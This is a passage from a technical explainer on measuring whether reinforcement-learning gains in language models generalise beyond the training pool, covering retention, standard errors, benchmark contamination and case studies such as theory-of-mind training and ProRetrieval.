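On the easiest ALFWorld chore, the RL model started at 91.9%, so it could gain at most 8.1 points, and it gained 3.6. Including this chore lowers the average in-distribution gain and therefore raises retention. Without it, retention falls from 0.63 to 0.49 for RL and from 0.96 to 0.75 for Meta-RL. A ceiling on the off-distribution set would lower retention. Errors in the answer key can also put the ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%.

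A floor at 0% also hides progress. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving each problem in a very hard set from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 500 problems and one answer to each, the most likely score is 0% both before and after training. The 0% scores that Sun and colleagues found on problems requiring a new strategy could hide similarly small improvements.

One remedy is to keep only problems that the base model solves some of the time, but this selection can bias the base score. Suppose the developer keeps the 300 tail problems that the base model failed, so the base model's score on them is 0%. If it tried them again, it might solve 45 of them (15%), because some of its failures were bad luck. Comparing the trained model with the 0% would credit training with 15 points that the base model could have scored without it. The developer can avoid this by selecting problems with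 one set of the base model's answers and measuring its score with a fresh set.

Another remedy is to change the scale with the probit transform, which *Agreement-on-the-Line* defines as the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost three times as much as one from 50% to 55%. In the invented example, retention is still 0.20 on this scale, but for π<sub>0</sub> with Flow-SDE it rises from 0.52 to 0.58. The transform is infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, so it can't help with those scores.

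### Recht's three terms

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) divided the difference between two test scores into three parts. They built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

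Let *S* be the original test set and *D* the distribution behind it, and let *S*′ and *D*′ be the new set and its distribution. If *L* is the model's error rate, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity term is the advantage a model gets from adjustments to the particular items in *S*, for example when researchers keep the version that scores best on them. The distribution term is the true difference in error between the two kinds of data. The sampling term is the luck involved in which items ended up in the new set. (Recht and colleagues call this term the "generalization gap".)

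For a tail split, *S* is the tail and *S*′ is the set from the other source. The 2.8 points of inflation from overlap belong to the adaptivity term, because Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. That leaves 23.2 of the 26 points for the distribution term and chance. The distribution term includes the difference in difficulty and whatever the model learned that works only on the pool. The base model's 2-point gap is an estimate of the difference in difficulty, and subtracting it leaves the 21.2 points from the earlier table.

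A single model's drop in accuracy on the new test images could come from researchers tuning their models to the old images or from a difference in distribution. To separate these causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models from about a decade of research. If researchers had been tuning to the old images, newer models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mainly from the new images being slightly harder.

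Later work supports that conclusion and explains much of the drop. Recht's team had matched new ImageNet images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image showed its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that this matching was biased (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Each frequency came from a limited number of workers, so selecting images by it introduces the same bias as selecting problems that the base model failed once. After they measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

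In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, John Miller (2022) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and also found no evidence that years of reuse had inflated scores. He cites similar results for other image benchmarks and for data-science competitions. The decomposition is still useful for organising a comparison, but these results concern repeated testing. They don't suggest that the adaptivity term is small when the model has trained on the test items themselves.

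### The line across models

Recht and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on the new images was close to a linear function of its accuracy on the old ones:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2\%$$

The slope of such a line is the difference in new accuracy between two models on it divided by their difference in old accuracy, so it is a retention measured between models. On CIFAR-10, a model that was 1 point better on the old images was typically 1.69 points better on the new ones, partly because good models had little room left to improve on the old set.

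Computing the gap in gains by subtracting one gain from the other assumes a slope of 1, meaning that a general improvement normally adds the same number of points on both sets. If the slope for ordinary models were 0.8, a 30-point gain on the tail would normally come with a 24-point gain on the other source. The invented model's gain of 6 would then be 18 points short instead of 24. A developer can check the slope by taking several models that didn't train on the pool and scoring them on both sets.

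The linear relation often holds, but not always. John Miller tested more than 100,000 models on over 60 distribution shifts and found it in most cases, across different model designs, training procedures and amounts of data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a strong linear fit for six of eight shifts and a weak one for the other two.

The linear relation between in-distribution and off-distribution accuracy can break down when training data contains misleading cues, such as a background that usually appears with one class. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped pattern in such cases. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that mislabelled or otherwise noisy training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse off-distribution. A training pool with a shared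 shortcut might produce the same effect.

Researchers now often control for in-distribution accuracy before they look for other effects on off-distribution accuracy. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually altered images, larger classifiers had higher off-distribution accuracy. But in one family of models, size correlated negatively with off-distribution accuracy (−0.36) after the study controlled for in-distribution accuracy, so the larger models' advantage came from their higher in-distribution accuracy.

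For language models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that in-distribution loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was a better guide to off-distribution performance than several properties of the model's internal representations. The residuals Boglioni and colleagues calculated served the same purpose as the correction in *CNS-Bench*. Their curves fitted the data only loosely, though, so a few fine-tuned checkpoints can't be expected to fall neatly on a line.

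### Error bars

If the four scores in the example are independent, the squared standard error of the gap in gains is the sum of their squared standard errors:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.40\times0.60+0.44\times0.56+0.38\times0.62}{500}}=4.3\text{ points}$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 15.5 to 32.5 points. The off-distribution gain alone has a standard error of 3.1 points, so its interval runs from just below 0 to about 12. On this calculation, the developer can't be sure the model gained anything on the other source.

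The calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference between the two models on each item instead. Models tend to agree on which questions are hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. Suppose the item-by-item results are:

| Set (invented) | Both models solve | Only trained model solves | Only base model solves | Neither solves |
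|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 180 | 170 | 20 | 130 |
| Other source | 170 | 50 | 20 | 260 |

If *u* is the share of problems that only the trained model solves and *v* is the share that only the base model solves, the gain is *u* − *v* and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{gain}}=\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.4 points for the tail gain and from 3.1 to 1.7 points for the gain on the other source. The 6-point gain on the other source now has an interval of about 3 to 9 points, so it is clearly above zero. The gap in gains has a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval of about 18 to 30. Pairing only works within each set, because the tail and the other source contain different problems. The standard error for retention is approximately 0.06, which gives an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

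Sampling several answers to each question does little to make a single score more precise, but it helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing can remove much of the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that using both can reveal differences several times smaller than an ordinary comparison can detect.

Related problems make all these standard errors too small, as they do with a grouped tail. Evan Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation between questions in the same group. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it was almost twice as large.

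For the gain on one set, let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the trained model's result on item *i* minus the base model's, with 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one, and let *d̄* be the average difference. The clustered standard error is then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

where *c* runs over the groups. If every problem is its own group, this is almost exactly the paired standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) achieves the same thing by resampling. It draws whole questions at random along with all their paraphrases, so that ten versions of one question don't count as ten pieces of evidence.

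Clustering may affect the two sets differently. A random tail of 500 from a pool with 400 templates would contain only one or two problems from most templates, so the correction for clustering would be small. But if the 500 problems from the other source came from 50 templates with ten problems each, and the differences *d<sub>i</sub>* within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the 6-point gain would rise from 1.7 to 2.3 points. Its interval would widen to about 1.5 to 10.5.

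Comparing many checkpoints or training methods takes more care, because the best of twenty will look good partly by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired and clustered standard errors to any number of models. In a test with six models and 1,497 questions, a claim that one model outranked another held up only if the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

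Scoring can add error too. If another language model grades the answers, the scores depend on which model the developer chooses and how they word its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in two applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% too small. Problems with numerical answers, like those in the invented pool, don't need a language model to grade them.

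None of these corrections covers variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed would draw different problems in a different order and produce a different model. Khatri and colleagues' 2-point margin for ScaleRL is based on this variation. To claim something about a training method and not just about one trained model, the developer has to repeat the training.

Suppose three runs of the hypothetical training give gaps in gains of 24, 19 and 27 points. Their mean is 23.3, with a standard error of 2.3. With only three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about 13 to 33 points. This interval covers only variation between runs on these test problems, and the choice of problems adds further uncertainty.

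## Does a large gap show that the model fitted the pool?

In the invented example, the model gained 27.2 points on the undrawn tail problems and only 6 points on the problems from the other source. A gap this large suggests that much of what the model learned works only on the pool. But a harder outside set or a change in how the model formats its answers could produce the same numbers, so the developer has to rule these out before drawing that conclusion.

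### Three imagined learners

Three hypothetical models start from the same base model and train on the same 4,000 draws. The memoriser shows only item memorisation, the task learner only general skill, and the template learner only pool-specific learning. The template learner picks up recipes such as multiplying a price by a quantity and subtracting the result from the value of a banknote, but can apply them only to problems worded in the pool's usual way.

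| Model (all invented) | Drawn problems | Undrawn tail problems | Other source | Drawn minus undrawn | Gap in gains (undrawn tail, other source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 40% | 38% | 0 | none |
| Memoriser | 95% | 40% | 38% | 55 points | 0 |
| Template learner | 75% | 75% | 38% | 0 | 35 points |
| Task learner | 75% | 75% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| The developer's model | 82.4% | 67.2% | 44% | 15.2 points | 21.2 points |

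The difference in scores between drawn and undrawn problems detects the memoriser but misses the template learner, which does equally well on both. The gap in gains detects the template learner, and it is correctly zero for the memoriser, but only if the developer has dropped the drawn problems from the tail. On the whole tail, with its 18% overlap, the memoriser would score 50% and seem to have gained 10 points that didn't carry over to the other source.

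Zhu and colleagues define a formal counterpart of the drawn–undrawn difference, which they call the prompt generalization gap:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ext}}=R-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bar r(x_i)$$

Here *R* is the population reward and *r̄*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the model's average reward on training prompt *x<sub>i</sub>* over all the answers it might give. The gap is far below zero for the memoriser but about zero for the template learner, because in the template learner's case both terms refer to prompts from the same distribution. Even a proof that the gap is small would therefore not show how well the model does on other sources.

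The developer's model gained 30 points on the whole tail. Of these, 2.8 points are inflation from drawn problems, 6 also appeared on the other source, and the remaining 21.2 did not. Attributing those 21.2 points to pool-specific learning requires further argument.

### The argument from a large gap

The argument has five premises:

1. Training effectively never used the tail problems that count towards the score.
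2. The tail contains the same mix of problems as the rest of the pool.
3. Problems from the other source require the same skill.
4. The two sets have similar base scores, difficulty and room for improvement.
5. No other change, such as a new answer format, explains the gain on the tail.

If all five hold, part of the gain is specific to the pool. The rest may reflect a general skill, as the 6-point gain on the other source suggests.

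Memorising the drawn problems can't explain most of the gain in the example. The base model already solved 40% of the tail, so getting all 91 drawn problems right would add at most 0.182 × 60 = 10.9 points. This limit assumes that no undrawn problem duplicates a drawn one, which the developer can check by comparing the texts.

The tail could still contain a different mix of problems from the rest of the pool. Shuffling before the cut prevents this, and the base model's scores can help reveal it. Even a well-cut tail shares the pool's shortcuts, as in the pneumonia data. The argument still holds, because gains from shortcuts are part of what the developer wants to detect.

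The outside problems might require an extra skill, such as reading a table, or be so hard that no training of this kind would help. The developer can test both possibilities by training a second copy of the base model on different problems from the outside source, using the same number of draws. If that copy's outside score rises from 38% to 68%, this kind of training can improve the score substantially, and training on the pool failed to teach what the outside set requires. If it reaches only 45%, the original model's 6-point gain was most of the improvement this kind of training could produce.

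The developer should also score the second copy on the tail. If it improves there too, the two sets share a skill. If training on each source helps only with that source, the scores alone can't show whether the sets need different skills or each has strong patterns of its own.

### When training changes only how the model answers

The base model may already have been able to solve many of the tail problems, and training may only have made it do so more reliably. In their position paper *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call this capability elicitation. They contrast it with capability creation, where training enables the model to do something it previously could not do in practice.

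Their mathematics shows how elicitation can produce a large gain. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from the base model. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the base model's probability of giving an answer, *q* the probability under the ideal solution to this trade-off, *R* the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. For two possible answers *a* and *b*,

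$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the base model reaches the correct answer to a problem but writes it in a form the checker accepts only 5% of the time. With a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. The success rate rises from 5% to 99.9%, though the model has learned no arithmetic. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but it moves the success rate in the same direction.

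Elicitation causes a gap if the new habit helps more on the pool than elsewhere. That isn't always the case, since a model that has learned to double-check its sums will probably do so on both sets. But suppose the tail's checker accepts only a bare number, while the other source's checker also accepts a full sentence. If 60 of the base model's 300 failures on the tail were correct answers written as sentences, its real score there was 52%. The whole-tail gain then falls from 30 points to 18, and the gap in gains from 24 to 12.

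The developer can check for this by grading all the saved answers with a single checker that accepts any correct answer, or by showing the base model a few examples of the required format. The developer can also have the base model answer each problem many times. Li and Liu point out that some behaviours rarely appear in a single attempt but appear regularly across many. If the base model solves most tail problems at least once in 16 attempts, training has probably made it more reliable, although a few of those successes may be lucky guesses.

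### Theory-of-mind training

A much larger gap than the invented one appears in a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets:

- **HiToM** has stories built from templates, in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. The questions ask about beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and so on.
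- **FANToM** has conversations that people join and leave, with two-choice questions about what someone who missed a part believes.
- **ExploreToM** has stories that were designed to be hard for language models.

Sarangi and Salam trained seven models, one for each possible combination of datasets. Each dataset supplied 900 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples. They trained each model for 10 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation examples.

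They also tested on two kinds of question that no model had trained on. One was OpenToM, a separate dataset of stories written by a language model. The other used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list, such as everyone who knows a certain fact. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the scores on each model's own training datasets in bold:

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
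|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason step by step) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | **82.9** | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | **91.5** | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | **85.1** | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | **81.2** | **92.0** | **81.1** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on FANToM raised accuracy by 64.5 points on FANToM and by 0.7 points on OpenToM, a retention of about 0.01. All seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% without training. The test had about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of around 2 points, and these differences are compatible with no change.

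The worst transfer result was a fall from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM after training on ExploreToM. The drop is at least three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance, but it may not mean that the model lost a skill. Guessing would give about 50% with two choices per question, so a model that scores 27% must often fail to give a usable answer or make a systematic error, perhaps by ignoring who was absent. Training on ExploreToM may have made one of these failures more common.

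The same low base score makes the rise to 91.5% less impressive. The model could achieve much of that rise by reversing a habit of choosing the wrong option, which is much easier than learning to track beliefs. Sarangi and Salam tried to discourage shortcuts of this kind by adding questions about true beliefs and plain facts to the FANToM training set.

The FANToM-trained model did no better than the untrained one on the list questions. Unfamiliar content can't explain this, because the conversations came from the same source as in training. The model's new ability seems tied to the two-choice format. However, listing everyone who knows something also takes more steps than judging one person, so the tasks differ in more than format.

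A fair comparison also requires prompting the base model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it scored only 29.6% on the lists. The trained models scored 11 to 16 points higher than that, but the instruction alone raised the base model's score by 13 points.

Perhaps the strongest evidence for a shortcut comes from HiToM. The untrained model generally did worse on more deeply nested beliefs, falling from 65.8% on first-order questions (what Anna believes) to 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on only the first three orders, the model scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones. Another model, trained only on fourth-order questions, fell to 35.0% on first-order ones, which it should have been able to answer if it had learned to follow four layers of belief.

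Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited patterns in the templates that are more predictive in the harder questions. This is plausible, but they infer the patterns from the scores and don't identify them. A developer who chose the fourth-order questions as an outside set would have seen a gain of 60 points and no sign of a problem.

The study meets the argument's first two premises fairly well. The test questions were separate from the training questions and came from the same datasets, although stories built from templates can be near-duplicates. OpenToM appears to test a similar skill, because its stories follow the same false-belief test that inspired HiToM, but some of its questions require a further inference from what a character believes.

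The role of room for improvement is less certain. OpenToM had about 40 points left to gain, but no model trained on it, so it is unclear how many of those points this kind of training could have gained. It is also unclear how much of the FANToM gain was a change of habit, given the below-chance score. Even so, pool-specific learning is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, at least for a 7B model with 900 examples per dataset.

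### Changing the pool at fixed compute

A larger or more varied set of stories might have taught the model something more general. A developer can test this by training several models on pools of different size or diversity, using the same number of draws for each, and scoring them all on the same outside set. This gives stronger evidence than a single gap. If the gap closes because the outside score rises, the original pool was limiting how well the model generalised.

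In the invented example, the developer could replace 15,000 of the 20,000 problems with ones by three new authors, none of them from the outside source. Suppose that after another 4,000 draws the outside gain rises from 6 to 18 points, while the gain on the new pool's tail stays near 27. Then the old pool's narrowness caused much of the gap, unless the new authors write very much like the outside source. If the outside gain stays at 6, the outside set may be too hard, or the new authors may be too similar to the old ones.

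Keeping compute fixed matters because extra training could also raise the outside score. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trains on pools of about 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts for 15 epochs each. The largest pool gets 60 updates and the smallest 15, so a better result from the largest pool could be due to its size or to the extra updates. With a fixed number of updates, each item in a larger pool comes up less often, but this is one of the ways a larger pool prevents memorisation.

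Adding more problems from the same templates makes memorising individual answers less useful, but a model that learned only the templates would still fail on other sources. The developer has to add new templates, authors or sources to counter pool-specific learning.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers ran the pool-size test on video games well before reinforcement learning was applied to reasoning in language models. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a seed, so a training pool can be any size.

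They trained agents on pools of 100 to 16,000 levels and on a practically unlimited supply. At the start of each episode, the program picked a level from the pool uniformly at random, much as the sampler does in the invented example. Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps.

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* trained game-playing agents on different numbers of levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially better on those levels than on new ones, and some of the gap remained at 16,000. Agents with unlimited levels, which saw about 2 million different ones, did best. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was sizeable even with 20,000 training levels.

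*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games, with pools of up to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the pool passed a certain size, making it larger also raised scores on the training levels. If the agents had only been memorising levels, those scores would have fallen, because there was more to memorise. The agents must have been learning things on some levels that helped them on others.

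In a further experiment, agents met the levels in a fixed order and moved to the next only after completing the current one. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

The pool size needed to close the gap depends on how varied the task is. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen's more varied games needed over 10,000.

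All these comparisons used new levels from the same generator as the training levels. They therefore measure the difference between levels that were drawn for training and levels that weren't, and they show that larger pools reduce memorisation of individual levels. They don't show whether an agent could play levels made by a different designer.

### More worlds or more variants

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training pool's diversity as well as its size. In agentic reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting through tools, for example editing code and running tests. The pool therefore contains both tasks and the environments where the model carries them out.

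In their main experiments on mathematics and coding, He and colleagues increased the number of environments from 8 to 256 while keeping training the same. Every run used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 updates. They fitted the results with the curve

$$L=K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty,\qquad L=-\log(\text{success rate})$$

where *D* is the number of environments, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that more environments can't remove, and α measures how fast the rest falls. They fitted the same kind of curve to the number of tasks. The exponent α was 0.41 for environments and 0.26 for tasks, so each doubling removed about 25% and 16% of the removable loss.

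They then changed only the random seeds and starting conditions of the environments, without changing how the environments worked. This gave an exponent of 0.07, or about 5% per doubling. Adding items to a pool can therefore do very little if the new items differ only superficially. Adding tasks also brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

An experiment with a fixed pool size is closest to the question of whether a model has fitted its pool. He and colleagues used 64 environments in every run but divided them differently between worlds and variants. A world is a code repository or an app, and a variant is the same world with, for instance, different tools or a different format for test results. They tested the models on software repositories they hadn't trained on and on app tasks that each needed at least one unfamiliar app:

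| Worlds × variants of each | Success on unseen repositories | Success on tasks with unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% |

With pool size, updates and compute held constant, training on more worlds raised success outside the pool. The models trained on a single world had evidently learned things that worked mainly in that world. But the benefit shrank quickly, and going from four worlds to eight added less than one point in each column.

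Success on web tasks also rose with the number of training websites, but this is weaker evidence because the web test used the same five websites as the training pool. Adding websites to training therefore also meant that the model had trained on more of the websites in the test.

These experiments measure success on held-out tests. The outside score rises with diversity, as we would expect if a narrow pool produced a larger gap, but the experiments don't measure the gap directly. That would also require scoring each model on new tasks in the worlds it trained on.

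Comparisons between pools can also go wrong if they rely on training reward. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares subsets of training problems over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Reward levelled off at about 0.78 on one subset and 0.27 on another, yet the low-reward subset led to better results on three outside benchmarks. Its reward may have been lower because its problems were harder. Developers who compare pools should score every model on the same outside set, and measure each in-distribution gain from the base model's score on that pool's own tail.

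### Pool-specific learning in readable form

In the study by Piao and colleagues, agents wrote instructions for themselves, called skills. Unlike a language model's weights, these skills show in plain words what an agent learned from a pool. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none. Most test sets had 40 tasks or fewer, so some skills are probably in the wrong group by chance.

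Piao and colleagues read the skills that transferred poorly and often found details of particular training tasks written as rules for all tasks. One skill specified column names and an output file as if every spreadsheet task used them. Another required the same checklist for every task, whether or not it applied.

A written rule that uses a column name found in only one training spreadsheet is an example of item memorisation. If many spreadsheets in the pool share the name, the rule is pool-specific, so it helps the agent with new spreadsheets from that pool but misleads it elsewhere.

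Two edits from one run on a biomedical data analysis benchmark show how such rules arise. In the second round of practice, the agent added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist and that tables have the right number of rows. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In the ninth round, the agent changed an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one, so that it always created one. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

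A developer who looked only at training scores would have preferred the harmful edit. With 40 tasks in each set, though, 5 points is two tasks, so these edits show that the problem can occur but give only a rough estimate of its size.

Piao and colleagues also asked a language model to judge skills from their text alone. In 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills from the same benchmark, the skill it rated higher also had the higher test score. It was much worse at predicting the effect of single edits. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual changes on spreadsheet tasks (0.39) and hardly at all on the biomedical ones, and it judged both of the edits above to be harmful. Even when a rule is in plain English, the developer has to test it on new tasks to find out whether it carries over.

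## Does a small gap show a general skill?

Suppose the invented model had solved 325 of the 500 problems from the other source (65%) instead of 220. Its gain there would be 27 points, almost the same as its 27.2-point gain on the undrawn tail problems. The developer might conclude that training had taught a general skill.

Showing that a skill is general takes more evidence than showing that it isn't, because a general skill has to work on items from any source. The skill isn't general if the gain disappears on even one fair outside set, but a gain that persists on one set could still disappear on others. Boglioni and colleagues found inconsistent correlations between outside sets, which suggests that this is a real risk.

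### What the argument assumes

For a small gap to show a general skill, the gain on the tail has to be real. The imagined memoriser had a gap in gains of zero only because it improved on neither set. The outside set also has to be far enough from the pool that pool-specific habits would fail there, and success on it has to require the skill, not just learning a new answer format or recalling a solution.

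If the other source used the same templates as the pool, the template learner would do equally well on both sets. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their small Oracle Performance Gap. There will also be hardly any gap if both sets are so easy that the model solves 98% of the problems in each.

Chance can also hide a real gap. If the two models' answers differed about as often on the outside set as on the tail, the standard error of the gap in gains would be about 3.5 points, so the measured gap of 0.2 points would be compatible with a true gap of 7 points. Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 2,500 problems in each set.

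### Human-written queries in ProRetrieval

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports small gaps for Qwen3-4B trained to turn search requests into programs. The requests cover a catalogue of 3,000 Amazon products and a collection of 5,000 Enron emails. One might ask for shoes that look like strappy heels but aren't made by Gucci. The program combines exact conditions, such as the brand, with searches by meaning or appearance.

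For most of the queries, software assembled a program from templates and GPT-4o rewrote it as an ordinary request. This gave 20,000 training queries and 3,000 test queries for each collection. Human annotators wrote another 300 queries per collection for the off-distribution test. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top search result was correct. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Products, generated queries | Products, human queries | Emails, generated queries | Emails, human queries |
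|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.7 | 11.3 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.0 | 68.3 | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| After GRPO as well | 80.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| After DAPO as well | 80.8 | 79.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

No raw gap exceeds 2.6 points. On emails, the base model already had a gap of that size, so the gap in gains for the final models is about zero. On products, retention is 0.97 for GRPO and 0.98 for DAPO.

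However, much of the gain came from learning to write valid programs. Only 16.9% of the base model's product programs ran, compared with 99.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Among the programs that ran, the share with a correct top result was about 69% before fine-tuning and 68% after, although the base model may have written working programs mainly for easier queries. Valid syntax and correct field names help with any query about the same database, whoever wrote the query, so they push retention towards 1.

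The later reinforcement learning is more informative, because almost all programs already ran by then. GRPO raised accuracy on products by a further 12.9 points on generated queries and 10 points on human ones, a retention of 0.78. You and colleagues call this improvement "fully preserved", but 300 queries are too few to establish that, since the GRPO model's accuracy on the human product queries has a standard error of 2.4 points.

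The human queries may also have been easier than the generated ones. The GRPO model's accuracy on generated product queries was 86.4% for those with one condition, 79.7% for two or three and 72.0% for four or five. If the annotators wrote 70% of their queries with one condition, 25% with two or three and 5% with more, a model that generalised perfectly would score about 84% on them, and the true gap would be nearly 6 points. The base model's similar scores on the two sets don't rule this out, because it failed most queries for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

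The result suggests that the model can handle requests that GPT-4o didn't phrase. It doesn't show that the model could search a database with unfamiliar fields, and You et al. list their reliance on a predefined set of fields as a limitation.

### AIME scores in ScaleRL

During ScaleRL training, Khatri and colleagues repeatedly tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily with training compute, and from this they make the broader claim that the model was "generalizing beyond the training data distribution".

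The rise shows that training improved performance on problems other than the held-out prompts. But AIME may not be far from the training pool, since both contain mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri and colleagues removed AIME 2024 problems from their initial supervised fine-tuning data but don't describe a similar check for the reinforcement-learning pool. If that pool contained some of the AIME problems or close copies, training on them would also raise AIME accuracy.

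The problems may also have been in the model's pretraining data. The competition took place in early 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, the larger of the two models in the study, came out in April 2025. If that data included published solutions, reinforcement learning could have made the model better at recalling them, which would also produce a smooth rise.

With only 30 problems, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of up to 9 points, so the trend is better evidence about these 30 problems than about competition mathematics in general. Khatri and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, saying that a full account of generalisation is beyond the scope of their work. They add that larger batches, longer answers and larger models seemed to help generalisation more than other choices.

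### Benchmarks the model already knew

There is direct evidence that some models knew public mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often they succeeded, in percent:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
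|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without some exposure to the problems in training. The models completed no problems from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which both appeared after Qwen2.5's release in September 2024.

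Some endings are easy to guess. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text. Results from shorter openings are therefore better evidence of memorisation.

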